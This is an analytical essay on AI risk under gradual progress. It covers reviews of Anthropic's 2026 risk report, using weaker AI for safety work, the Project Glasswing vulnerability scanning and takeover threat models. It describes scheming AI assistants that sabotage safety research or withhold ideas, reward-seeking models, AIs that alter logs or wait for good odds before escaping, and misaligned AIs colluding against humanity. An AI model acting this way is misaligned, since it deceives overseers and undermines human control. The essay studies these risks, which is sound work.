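Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, and they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

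METR describes the review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review therefore gives an informed assessment of Anthropic's argument, but the reviewers did not independently investigate its models.

Reassurance of this kind does not last long as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that an attempt to act on them would succeed one time in a thousand. The risk is then one in 10,000. If a later model is just as likely to have dangerous aims, but an attempt would succeed one time in five, the risk is one in 50. That is 200 times higher, even though alignment methods have not become worse. If people had good evidence that the chance of dangerous aims was only 0.1%, the same increase in ability would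 leave the risk at one in 5,000.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on lessons from earlier systems. It claims that experience with previous Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones, but lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Later events can also change how people interpret earlier experience. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from the newest model is still low, but disputes Anthropic's decision that the model has not crossed a separate threshold for automated research.

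Assessments also take time. Anthropic's report covered the models it had in July. METR published its review on 20 October, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Mythos 5.2 followed less than three weeks later. If the argument for safety is that a model can't do much harm, someone has to make that argument again for each new model, quickly enough for the conclusion to affect whether developers use the model.

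People can reasonably think well of current models and still be alarmed about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that most current models seem pretty well aligned but that serious worries about future systems remain.

### A stronger test of transfer

Most of this evidence comes from examining models after training. Developers can then adjust the training until the tests look good, and can explain almost any result as a lesson that carried over. The evidence would be more convincing if they had to predict what the next model would do.

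Before training a model, developers could publish how often they expect it to misbehave in various kinds of situation, with a range for each estimate, and say where they expect their current methods to stop working. An outside body could then write the test scenarios and keep them secret so that nobody could train on them. If developers gave 20 ranges with 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the measured rate. If only ten did, the developers would not understand their methods well, even if the model misbehaved less than predicted in every case they got wrong.

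The forecasts should also be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming the next model will behave like the last one. Otherwise, a good record on small upgrades could just mean that little had changed. Forecasting two or three generations ahead would be harder and more informative, particularly if the models gained new tools or were trained in a new way in between.

Such forecasts could settle some of the disagreement between the studies above. If teaching a model reasons changes its motives, it should stay honest even when it believes the grader rewards lying. If varied training makes reward-seeking dominant, the gap that Højmark and colleagues measured should widen. Researchers could register both predictions now and run the o3 experiment on released models and their successors. This would be a harder test of the theory than the Price equation has had so far, because explaining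 how a trait changed during training is easier than forecasting how it will change in a model that doesn't exist yet.

Forecasting how behaviour changes with temptation would also be useful. Researchers could vary how much a model appears to gain by breaking a rule, in settings where it can do no real damage. If misbehaviour rises from 1% to 2% to 4% as the apparent gain grows, that rise is the most important result, and a reassuring average would hide it. If the rate stays flat over a wide range of gains, that is better evidence than another perfect score on a familiar test, provided the model treats the opportunity as real. The before-and-after argument would still apply to the last step, from apparent opportunities to a real chance of taking over.

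Gradual progress makes this kind of testing possible because it gives developers a series of models to make predictions about. Mythos 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. At that pace, developers could check three rounds of forecasts in about seven months. Faster progress would leave them less time to find out why a forecast failed before training the next model.

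## Using weaker AI to prepare for stronger AI

Weaker AI can do more than show developers what goes wrong. It can also do part of the work of making stronger AI safe, and this is probably the best reason to expect a world changed by AI to cope better. Carlsmith calls the idea "AI for AI safety" and divides the work into three kinds:

- *Safety progress* improves people's ability to develop more capable AI without losing control of it. AI can run alignment experiments. It can also make the rest of the world harder to attack, for instance by repairing software that a rogue AI might break into.
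- *Risk evaluation* improves people's ability to tell how dangerous a system is, or how dangerous the next one will be. AI can design tests, build small misaligned models for researchers to study, and make forecasts.
- *Capability restraint* improves people's ability to hold back when going ahead would be unsafe. AI can help rivals find a deal they both prefer to racing, or help design chips that let inspectors check what a data centre is doing.

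Each kind makes the others more useful. If tests suggest that a laboratory's next model could evade its monitoring, the laboratory has a reason to wait. An agreement with its rivals might let it wait three months, and AI researchers might fix the monitoring in that time.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two competing loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI does better AI research, which produces still better AI. In the safety loop, AI that people can already use safely improves the three kinds of work above. People can then safely use more capable AI, which does the next round of safety work better. The aim is for the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to hold it back. Holding it back also limits safety research, because researchers then have only the AI that already exists to help them.

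AI can speed up both capability and safety work and still leave the safety work finishing later. Suppose a laboratory's next model needs twelve months of each. AI does 95% of the capability work ten times faster, but only 80% of the safety work, because people have to check the rest themselves. The model is then ready after 1.7 months and the safety work after 3.4, so the laboratory has to wait about seven weeks or go ahead with the safety work unfinished. If AI could not help with safety at all, the wait would be more than ten months, so its help greatly reduces the restraint needed but does not eliminate it.

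One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that its framework includes only one developer. Each developer has its own most capable model and its own limit on what it can handle safely, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith says he left such complications out to keep the framework simple. They matter in practice. If a careful laboratory waits seven weeks and a careless one uses the time to overtake it, the wait achieves little unless the careful laboratory shares what it has learned.

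### Useful enough to help, too weak to take over

The best time to use AI this way is when it is capable enough to improve safety work radically but still has no realistic way to disempower humanity. Carlsmith calls this the "sweet spot". How long it lasts depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI. If AI helps to secure the world's computers, a system that could have seized them last year may no longer be able to, so the sweet spot extends to more capable systems. It may also begin earlier for some tasks than for others, because helping diplomats to negotiate may take less ability than solving alignment.

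This gives a reason to save restraint for later. A six-month pause before AI can help much yields six months of safety research. The same pause when AI makes researchers five times as productive yields thirty months' worth. But Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is decisive. Early pauses might make later ones easier by giving people practice in coordinating, and others may doubt a developer who promises to race now and slow down at the last moment. A late pause may also be more expensive, once more of the economy depends on AI.

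There may be no sweet spot, because AI that can transform safety research may already be able to take over. The sweet spot may also pass too quickly. If it spans three doublings of capability, it lasts a year when each doubling takes four months, but under nine months when the first takes four months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. Even if the sweet spot lasts long enough, people might fail to get good safety work out of the AI.

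Beyond the sweet spot, people can still use AI for safety, but they depend on the AI choosing not to take over. As Carlsmith understands their view, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think people should not count on AI's help. In their view, people would first have to enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced researchers solve alignment, which would probably require a long global pause. Carlsmith supports cautious work on enhancement but thinks a sustained pause would be hard to achieve, so he considers it foolish to give up on AI help before seriously trying to get it.

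### Changing which tools come first

People can influence which uses of AI arrive first. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that even small changes in timing could matter if they make a defence arrive before the dangerous capability it counters, instead of after. Suppose AI that can design a dangerous virus will arrive in 20 months, and AI that can reliably spot orders for its DNA will arrive in 23. Bringing the second forward by four months would put the defence in place a month before the danger.

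Forethought, a research group, recommends three sorts of tool:

- Tools for understanding, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers. If two governments both trust a forecaster with a good record, they may at least agree on what will happen if they race.
- Tools for coordination. An AI negotiator could compare thousands of possible deals, or learn each side's private limits without revealing them. An AI inspector could confirm that a country is keeping a treaty without carrying its secrets home.
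- Tools against particular dangers, such as automated alignment research, better information security and systems that detect new pandemics.

Companies will build the most profitable tools soon anyway, so outsiders might speed those up by only a few weeks. They may be able to speed up tools with less commercial appeal, such as those for verifying treaties, by many months or even years. Supporters can collect training data, write tests that developers can train against, persuade laboratories to set aside computing power, and prepare the institutions that will use the tools. None of this requires everyone's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous capability often does.

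Some of these tools are also dangerous. Forethought warns that better coordination could help a small clique seize and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats. Lizka Vaintrob, who co-wrote the Forethought piece, argues elsewhere that influencing which changes earlier AI brings first could be one of the best ways to deal with later AI. A commenter replied that an authoritarian-leaning government might get the best strategic advice first and use it to entrench itself, perhaps without the public ever learning that the technology existed. Who gets access first can therefore matter as much as the order in which the tools appear.

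*Defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, applies the same idea to technology in general. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in 2023. Carlsmith describes its aim as developing defensive, decentralised and democratic technologies faster than harmful ones, to protect against dangers such as pandemics, authoritarian rule and AI. Carlsmith's own proposal is narrower, which makes it easier to see how one advance could help produce the next. Unlike a better face mask, which does not help anyone design the next mask, safer AI can help make the next AI safe.

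In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues start, as Toner does, from the spread of capabilities beyond their first developers. They divide society's possible responses into avoiding a harmful use of AI, defending against it, and remedying the damage. For AI-assisted fraud, a country could make the fraud illegal, have banks delay unusual transfers, and compensate the victims. Such measures would help against many people with moderately capable AI, but less against a system that could defeat all of a country's defences at once.

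### Work that is hard to check

Developers can get good work out of AI only if they can tell good work from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes research by how people judge it. Much capability research aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people argue over what a result means but can run another experiment. The hardest kind to judge is conceptual research, such as deciding whether a safety argument for a new system has missed a danger. People can only think about it and debate it, and the record of philosophy and futurism suggests they may never agree.

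He replies that researchers should automate the experimental work first and use it to get better at checking everything else. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to work with the AI and see whether they reach the right answers. If a method of supervising the AI works in this test, it has some chance of working on questions nobody has answered. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them.

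This is a promising way to deal with honest mistakes. Alignment experiments also have some practical advantages, since researchers can inspect a model far more easily than a brain and often need less computing power than capability researchers do. But a mistake can do much more harm. A laboratory can try again after a flawed idea ruins a training run, but it may not be able to if a flawed safety argument leads it to deploy a dangerous system.

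### Helpers with their own aims

An AI assistant with hidden aims might do good capability work while quietly sabotaging safety work. It might also withhold its best ideas, which is harder to catch because there is no faulty work to find. A manager has to review code much more strictly when the employee who wrote it may be trying to ruin the company than when the only concern is honest errors. Scientific review has seldom had to be that strict.

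Carlsmith sees three ways around this. The first AIs able to do top-level alignment research may not be scheming, particularly if they resemble current models and each does a limited task that requires no long-term goals. If they are scheming, researchers may be able to detect and prevent it. If that fails, people could still use the scheming AIs for work people can check very thoroughly, while blocking every route to escape. Carlsmith finds the last option frightening and thinks developers heading towards it should look for another plan first.

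How reassuring the first answer is depends on experiments like those on OpenAI's o3, in which training made the model more responsive to what its grader wanted. A model that seeks reward may write the safety research its reviewers like best, even if it isn't plotting anything. The third answer is safest for mathematics, code and repeatable experiments. It helps little with conceptual work, where a saboteur would be most likely to succeed.

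### Help that comes late or gets too little money

AI may be able to automate capability research well before it can help much with safety. Carlsmith expects that an AI able to take over could also do alignment research as well as the best people, so there should be some period when AI can usefully help, though it might last only weeks. Forethought's advice suggests a partial remedy: preparing data, tests and working methods in advance so that safety teams can start using a model the day it becomes good enough.

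Even then, companies may use too little of their AI for safety work. Carlsmith has no clever solution and says people simply have to make the time and the investment. Commercial incentives will help a little, because companies that sell AI for medicine or business strategy also need ways to check work that has no simple score. But they have less reason to pay for checks that would withstand deliberate sabotage.

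Even a small share of a laboratory's AI agents could do a lot of safety research. If the agents together do as much work as 100,000 researchers, assigning 2% of them to safety would be like having 2,000 full-time safety researchers. But the other 98% would be bringing the next model closer, and the laboratory may not have enough people to judge the safety agents' work.

### A trial in software security

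Software defenders had a chance to try this idea in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic gave a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model, to a group of technology and security firms instead of releasing it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. The programme, Project Glasswing, let defenders look for flaws before attackers had a similar model. It began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June.

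A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that send queries on some topics to a weaker model. The restricted period had lasted nine weeks. By convention, software makers get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details, so a flaw reported on the first day could have stayed unfixed for almost four weeks after the general release without missing that deadline. The safeguards may have continued to protect people after the release. But on 22 May, only 18 days before the release, Anthropic had said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a model.

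In about a month, partners searching for flaws found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026) preserves the May counts of reported and patched flaws, and Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November counts.

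| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that AI had found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled to about 4,500. At three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear that backlog, even if no more reports came in. Some reports will never need a patch, since Anthropic sent more than 3,200 without an outside check, often because maintainers had asked to see every finding.

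Critics usually cite a worse figure, which comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with a status for each finding. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, analyzed the ledger and found 217 flaws listed as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that the 217 are part of the 629, because the dashboard includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. The 629 is the better measure of how much software has a fix. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

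VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also interprets a jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November, as a sign that other people find the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. This is probably wrong, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings.

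### Why fixing lags behind

A model can search for flaws continuously, but someone has to confirm each one, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is still limited by how many findings people can validate. Maintainers have the same problem, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

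Organisations fix flaws faster when they own the code and pay people to maintain it. Companies using Claude to scan their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Careful checking before reporting also seems to help. Cornelißen, who runs a small scanning project that verifies every finding first, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. However, checking every finding limits how many flaws anyone can report.

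AI cannot yet take over the repairs without close supervision. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complicated security flaws. The models seldom succeeded. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. Six hard cases are weak evidence about ordinary bugs, but they show how work that looks finished can shift the effort to whoever has to check it, much as Carlsmith fears for safety research.

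Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained 100,222 entries by 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI but credits only 442 entries to Anthropic, so clearly many others are also using AI to find flaws. The increase is partly good news, because most of these flaws already existed and nobody could fix them until somebody found them.

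Attackers also benefit. They have exploited a steady 1.4% or so of known flaws, so twice as many known flaws means about twice as many attacks to defend against. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a narrower count from Google, in which attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers think attackers increasingly use AI to study published patches, which reveal where the unpatched versions are weak. Once a fix is released, defenders therefore have to install it before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. Only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic are known to have been exploited, but that could be because the flaws were unimportant or because defenders fixed them first.

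AI speeds up finding software flaws before it speeds up fixing them, so defenders can be worse off for a while even if software ends up much safer. Something similar could happen in alignment. If a laboratory's agents report 200 possible signs of misalignment a week and its researchers can investigate ten, the laboratory will know about far more problems than it can solve and may struggle to pick out the important ones. Before AI starts reporting problems in such large numbers, people who want to use weaker AI to prepare should therefore fund reviewers, maintainers and faster ways to install repairs.

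### Early notice in cryptography

Early notice should work better where the findings are few and easy to check. For example, lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, protects data with math problems about grids of points in many dimensions. A laboratory's AI might find a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than anyone had expected, though not fast enough to break the standards in use.

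Experts could judge such a result fairly quickly if it came as a single paper with a computer-checked proof, rather than as thousands of candidate flaws. They could then start work on a replacement while the standards still held. Much would depend on who found the attack, because a hostile government with the same AI might keep it secret and work on improving it.

The notice would give organisations more time but would not make the replacement much faster, because agreeing on a new standard and installing it in every bank and ministry would still happen largely at human speed.

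## Facing a dangerous system when others are nearly as capable

How capable an AI must be to be dangerous depends on what it faces. Some people expect the systems just short of dangerous AI to be as useless as chimpanzees. Christiano replied that even the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee could almost certainly have overpowered the world of 2018. But if takeoff is continuous, that system will instead face people who already have systems almost as strong.

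Suppose an AI can take over if it is eight times as capable as the systems defending against it, and the best systems double in capability every four months. If the defenders' systems score 10, an AI that scores 80 is dangerous. A year later, the defenders' systems score 80, and an AI must score 640 to be dangerous. On these assumptions, an AI is dangerous if it is a year ahead of the defenders' systems, whatever its score.

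The danger depends, though, on a system's lead over the AI that defenders actually use. If power companies and ministries run AI that is a year behind the best, every leading laboratory's newest model has an eightfold advantage over them, even if the laboratories are level with each other. Slow adoption by defenders therefore keeps the level of capability at which a system becomes dangerous low.

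### Letting the defenders improve too

In one branch of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a misaligned AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029.

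Buterin estimates that better defences might cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 18. Cleaner air might contribute a factor of 4, telling people within hours that they are infected a factor of 3, and a modest boost to immunity a factor of 1.5. Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so these defences would bring the average below one and the outbreak would die out. He concedes that nobody could install all this quickly today, but argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with lamps, sensors and filters. The defences needn't be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

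He says this works only if the attacker does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, mostly disputes a more basic assumption, that the second-strongest AI would be on people's side. He imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their rivals during 2028, so that misaligned systems do nearly all the research. Abram Demski, another safety researcher, adds that those systems would also design the defences, and could leave out the one that mattered or build it badly.

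Davidson thinks people might notice. They could ask the AI for the fifty best defensive projects, ask human experts for their own fifty, and investigate any good idea the AI had missed. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what an omission meant. He says AI companies already neglect reforms that outsiders consider important, and this doesn't create a consensus that the companies are dangerous.

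Yudkowsky asks why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, nobody had built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. One missing product is weak evidence that defence falls behind, but the backlog of unpatched software flaws also suggests that it does. Buterin's argument shows that defences could improve a great deal, but it assumes that somebody has a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the best one and began installing the defences before the attack.

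### How far ahead is far enough?

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, accepts that a twelve-month lead might bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to take over the world. But he argues that in a slow takeoff, the world has already accelerated so much that getting twelve months ahead is about as hard as it would have been to build aeroplanes thirty years before anyone else.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts a similar speedup but draws the opposite conclusion. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between four months and three years equals thirty years at the old pace. He thinks thirty years was often enough for a decisive advantage. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he believes the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. Technology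 companies often have leads of months or years. Leaks and spying depend on people, so he doesn't expect them to speed up nearly as much as research.

A commenter doubted the German example because the factories and oilfields of 1910 could not have kept a 1939 army moving. The commenter also pointed out that the United States invaded Afghanistan with about a thirty-year lead in weapons and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have seized western Europe before its supplies ran out, then reorganised the industry there. An AI with better technology would also need chips, electricity and factories, so its lead would help it less if people could cut those off.

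Christiano's main objection was economic. A company that keeps its best technology to itself gives up the revenue from selling it, which it could have spent on chips and other firms' inventions. In an economy growing very fast, rivals that trade would soon outspend it. He agreed, though, that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerates.

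A few months after writing the post, Kokotajlo realized that his argument had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a laboratory has 100 ideas that nobody else has, and its rivals find 100 a year, it is a year ahead. Once the rivals find 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put it only five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 secret ideas, which are hard to accumulate if most discoveries are public and help everyone equally.

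He still thinks a company could gain a decisive advantage if about 30% of the important research happened inside it when takeoff began. That seems more plausible now than in 2019, because a laboratory can keep its newest model for its own research. He also points out that a company, or an AI that had taken control of one, might gain influence over a government through lobbying and dirty tricks, without having to defeat it in battle.

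By 2025 Kokotajlo was worried about much shorter leads. He feared that trustworthy AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose, and said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the best. Davidson replied that a takeover requires years of physical construction, so a six-month lag sounded manageable.

At one doubling every four months, a six-month lead is a 2.8-fold advantage and a three-month lead is a 1.7-fold one. Only the six-month lead is enough if a takeover requires a twofold advantage, and neither is enough if it requires an eightfold one. Nobody knows how large an advantage a takeover requires, and the answer probably differs between hacking a government and fighting a war, so this disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

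### Careful systems against careless ones

Having many capable AIs also means that some of them may be dangerous. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that this makes slow takeoff worse in some ways. Making an AI safe probably makes it somewhat less capable. In a fast takeoff, the first aligned AI faces only humans, so it only has to be capable enough to stop anyone from building a misaligned one. In a slow takeoff, it may have to compete with misaligned superintelligences that people have already deployed, and stay safe while doing so.

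Christiano agreed that neither scenario is strictly easier. Some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast, and in a messy world neither kind is very likely to work. A plan that works in several simple scenarios has a better chance of working in the real world.

His own hope for a world of many AIs relies on what he calls *strategy-stealing*. If people with aligned AI control most of the world's resources, they can copy whatever a misaligned AI does to gain influence. If they hold 99% of resources and the misaligned AI holds 1%, for example, they could divide into 99 groups, each as large as the misaligned AI and following its strategy. On average they would keep their 99%, and they could do better by working together to shut down the misaligned AI.

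This works only if aligned systems are as good as misaligned ones at every useful strategy. The careful side falls behind if safety testing always delays its models, or if the best strategy is one it refuses to copy, such as threatening to release a virus. Kokotajlo expects that doing what is needed to align its systems would put a company more than three months behind. If he is right, a careful company could stay within three months of its rivals only if they slowed down too.

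### Whose side would the other systems take?

Several misaligned AIs might not restrain one another. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

Davidson asked why the AIs would make a deal with each other rather than with people. Any AI could betray the plot in return for a reward. People can also use courts and contracts to make their promises believable, whereas an AI that is planning a coup has just shown its partners that it breaks promises. Another commenter suggested that a misaligned AI might prefer 80% of the future in a deal with humanity to a third of it in a deal with two other AIs.

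Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that people could not enforce such a deal or check whether the AI meant to keep it, since the AI might rig any tool it gave them for checking. Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer a large share of the future, though he and Davidson agreed that a much smaller share might satisfy an AI that cares little about having more. Finnveden also thought that once AIs passed some level of ability, people could no longer judge which one was telling the truth about the others, but he accepted that collusion was not certain.

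How well other AIs can protect people depends partly on how many of them are truly separate. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, then about ten minds decide almost everything. If each of ten AIs independently had a 30% chance of exposing a plot, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 97%. If similar training made all ten choose alike, the chance would be only 30%. For other AIs to protect people, they must have different aims as well as different owners, and somebody must be able to act on what they reveal.

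### One weak point may be enough

Even aligned systems with plenty of computing power might lose if attacking is easier than defending. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI has to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. An attacking AI can spread to any server it can break into and hire people with stolen money. If it gained decisive power without breaking any law, nobody would have the legal authority to stop it. Defenders also have some advantages, such as legitimate money, public trust and help from the authorities.

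The same analysis rates biology as strongly favouring attackers and computer security as moderately favouring them. It rates the balance in persuasion as unclear and in physical defence as dependent on circumstances. These ratings are speculative. The analysis also proposes a "single domain theorem", which holds that if an attacker can win in even one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, defences in the other domains don't matter.

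The important question is whether a breach in any single domain is sufficient. Suppose defenders have an independent 95% chance of holding out in each of six domains. An attacker that needs only one breach, in any domain, succeeds about 26% of the time. An attacker that has to break through in two particular domains succeeds 0.25% of the time. A virus alone might be enough to kill a great many people, but taking over also requires running power stations and factories afterwards, which may give defenders in other domains a chance to respond.

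Buterin has argued that strong defences in one domain can make up for weak ones in another. Cannons made castles useless, but it is not clear that they gave attackers the advantage in war as a whole. Strong defences in one domain can compensate in this way when an attacker needs to succeed in both, but secure computers won't protect anyone from a biological virus that is already spreading.

He also prefers defences that make everyone harder to hurt, which he calls armouring the sheep, to hunting down attackers, because a powerful AI could take over a central system built for hunting and use it to attack. Kokotajlo replies that hunting is sometimes the only option. Societies catch murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks the most powerful AIs, at least, have to be trustworthy themselves.

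Even if alignment were solved, an AI that obeys its owner would still be dangerous if the owner wanted to take over. Whether everyone else's obedient AIs could stop it would depend on the balance between attack and defence.

### If nobody wins quickly

A world of many capable AIs might avoid a sudden takeover and still go badly. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raemon (2025) deliberately accepts most of what optimists hope for. In this scenario, superintelligence is somewhat nice, experiments on near-human AI are reasonably informative about slightly superhuman AI, and people use AIs they can control to build defences that detect and stop any system trying to improve itself explosively. But nobody can arrange a global halt, and nobody fully solves alignment, so people can't safely rely on AI far smarter than themselves.

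His guess is that most biological humans would still die, or die out, within about 10 to 80 years, and he considers 80 very unrealistic. The argument goes as follows:

1. People and AIs can easily copy and modify digital minds.
2. At least one line of these minds is "grabby", meaning that it tries to take as many resources as it can.
3. The solar system eventually runs out of unclaimed resources, and others have already claimed or are fighting over those further away.
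4. No single authority or coalition is strong enough to stop the grabby minds.
5. Those that take the most make the most copies, so natural selection favours them over minds that leave room for humans.

Compound growth can quickly make a small minority dominant. If 1% of AIs double their resources every year while the rest grow theirs by 50%, the first group holds more than half of the total after 16 years. The first generations of AI may be kind, but their successors also have to stay kind under this competitive pressure. Because these minds think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, a lot of selection could happen within one human lifetime.

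Raemon illustrates the temptation with *Factorio*, a video game in which a stranded player builds factories on an alien planet. He tried not to harm the native creatures, but the only oil he could find at first lay under one of their colonies, and removing the colony would have been very convenient. Real empires have often given in to similar temptations. Humans would be slow and weak compared with advanced AIs, and would hold resources that the AIs could use.

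He says he has a lot of uncertainty about his model and considers the optimistic starting assumptions very unrealistic. Superintelligences that still cared about people could agree to prevent this outcome, and he thinks they probably would, but they would have to do so while they were still dominant. Even a year's delay might be enough for many generations of grabbier minds to evolve.

One commenter defends muddling through because they see no better option, though they don't claim it is likely to work. Someone who saw the first steam engines in 1712 might have guessed that they would power mills and ships, but could not have foreseen electricity, nuclear weapons or the internet. In the commenter's view, a detailed plan made then for a permanently good future would have failed, and might have done great harm. The commenter also finds the idea of a body powerful enough to enforce safeguards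 forever frightening, especially if today's leaders controlled it.

Raemon agrees that nobody could have planned the whole Industrial Revolution. He says the inventor of the cotton gin hoped it would make slavery less bad, but it led to much more slavery. He still thinks people can rule out some plans in advance, and he accepts that they might muddle through until they find lasting safeguards. But he rejects the idea that they could muddle along forever without them.

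His argument depends most on steps 4 and 5. If a coalition can enforce limits on expansion, selection need not favour those who grab the most. As another commenter points out, if defenders can hold a region of space against any attacker, or make attacking it not worthwhile, people who fall behind lose the rest of the universe but not their lives. Muddling through depends on people, or AIs that care about them, keeping enough power to correct their mistakes. Faster AI makes that harder because it leaves less time for each correction.

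## Whether warnings lead to action

People can correct a mistake only once they know about it, and many who think gradual progress is safer count on warning events to reveal mistakes. But a warning event protects people only if seven things go right.

| Step | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| An incident happens | A capable AI with hidden aims waits until it expects to succeed |
| Somebody detects it | Nobody is monitoring that system, or the AI has altered the logs |
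| They disclose it | A company fears lawsuits or embarrassment |
| Investigators find the cause | They repair the first fault they come across and stop looking |
| People with power believe it | They dismiss it as a quirk of an artificial test, or have heard too many warnings already |
| Somebody adopts a measure that fits | The measure stops a repeat of the same incident but not the next kind |
| The measure lasts | It is expensive, and rivals who do without it get ahead |

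A chain of fairly reliable steps can still be unreliable. If there are seven steps and each works 90% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain works about 48% of the time. If one of those steps works only 30% of the time, the chain works about 16% of the time. Raising that step to 60% would double the chain's success rate, while making one of the other six perfect would raise it only to 18%, so it helps to know which step is weakest. The events of 2026 are a good place to look, because several organisations lost control of AI agents within a few weeks of each other.

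### How many warnings to expect

An AI that is patient and good at judging its chances will give few warnings, because it will rarely make an attempt that fails. Suppose misaligned AIs repeatedly try to escape human control, and people learn nothing between attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, people will see an average of 19 failures before the first success. If the AIs wait for a 50% chance, the average falls to one. If they wait for a 90% chance, there is only a 10% chance that people will see any failure first.

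An AI might still act despite poor odds if it expects developers to retrain or replace it soon. Warnings also become more likely as the number of misaligned agents grows. If one in 200 is rash enough to act too early, a group of 1,000 has a 99% chance of including at least one rash agent. The patient agents would have to restrain any rash ones to avoid being exposed.

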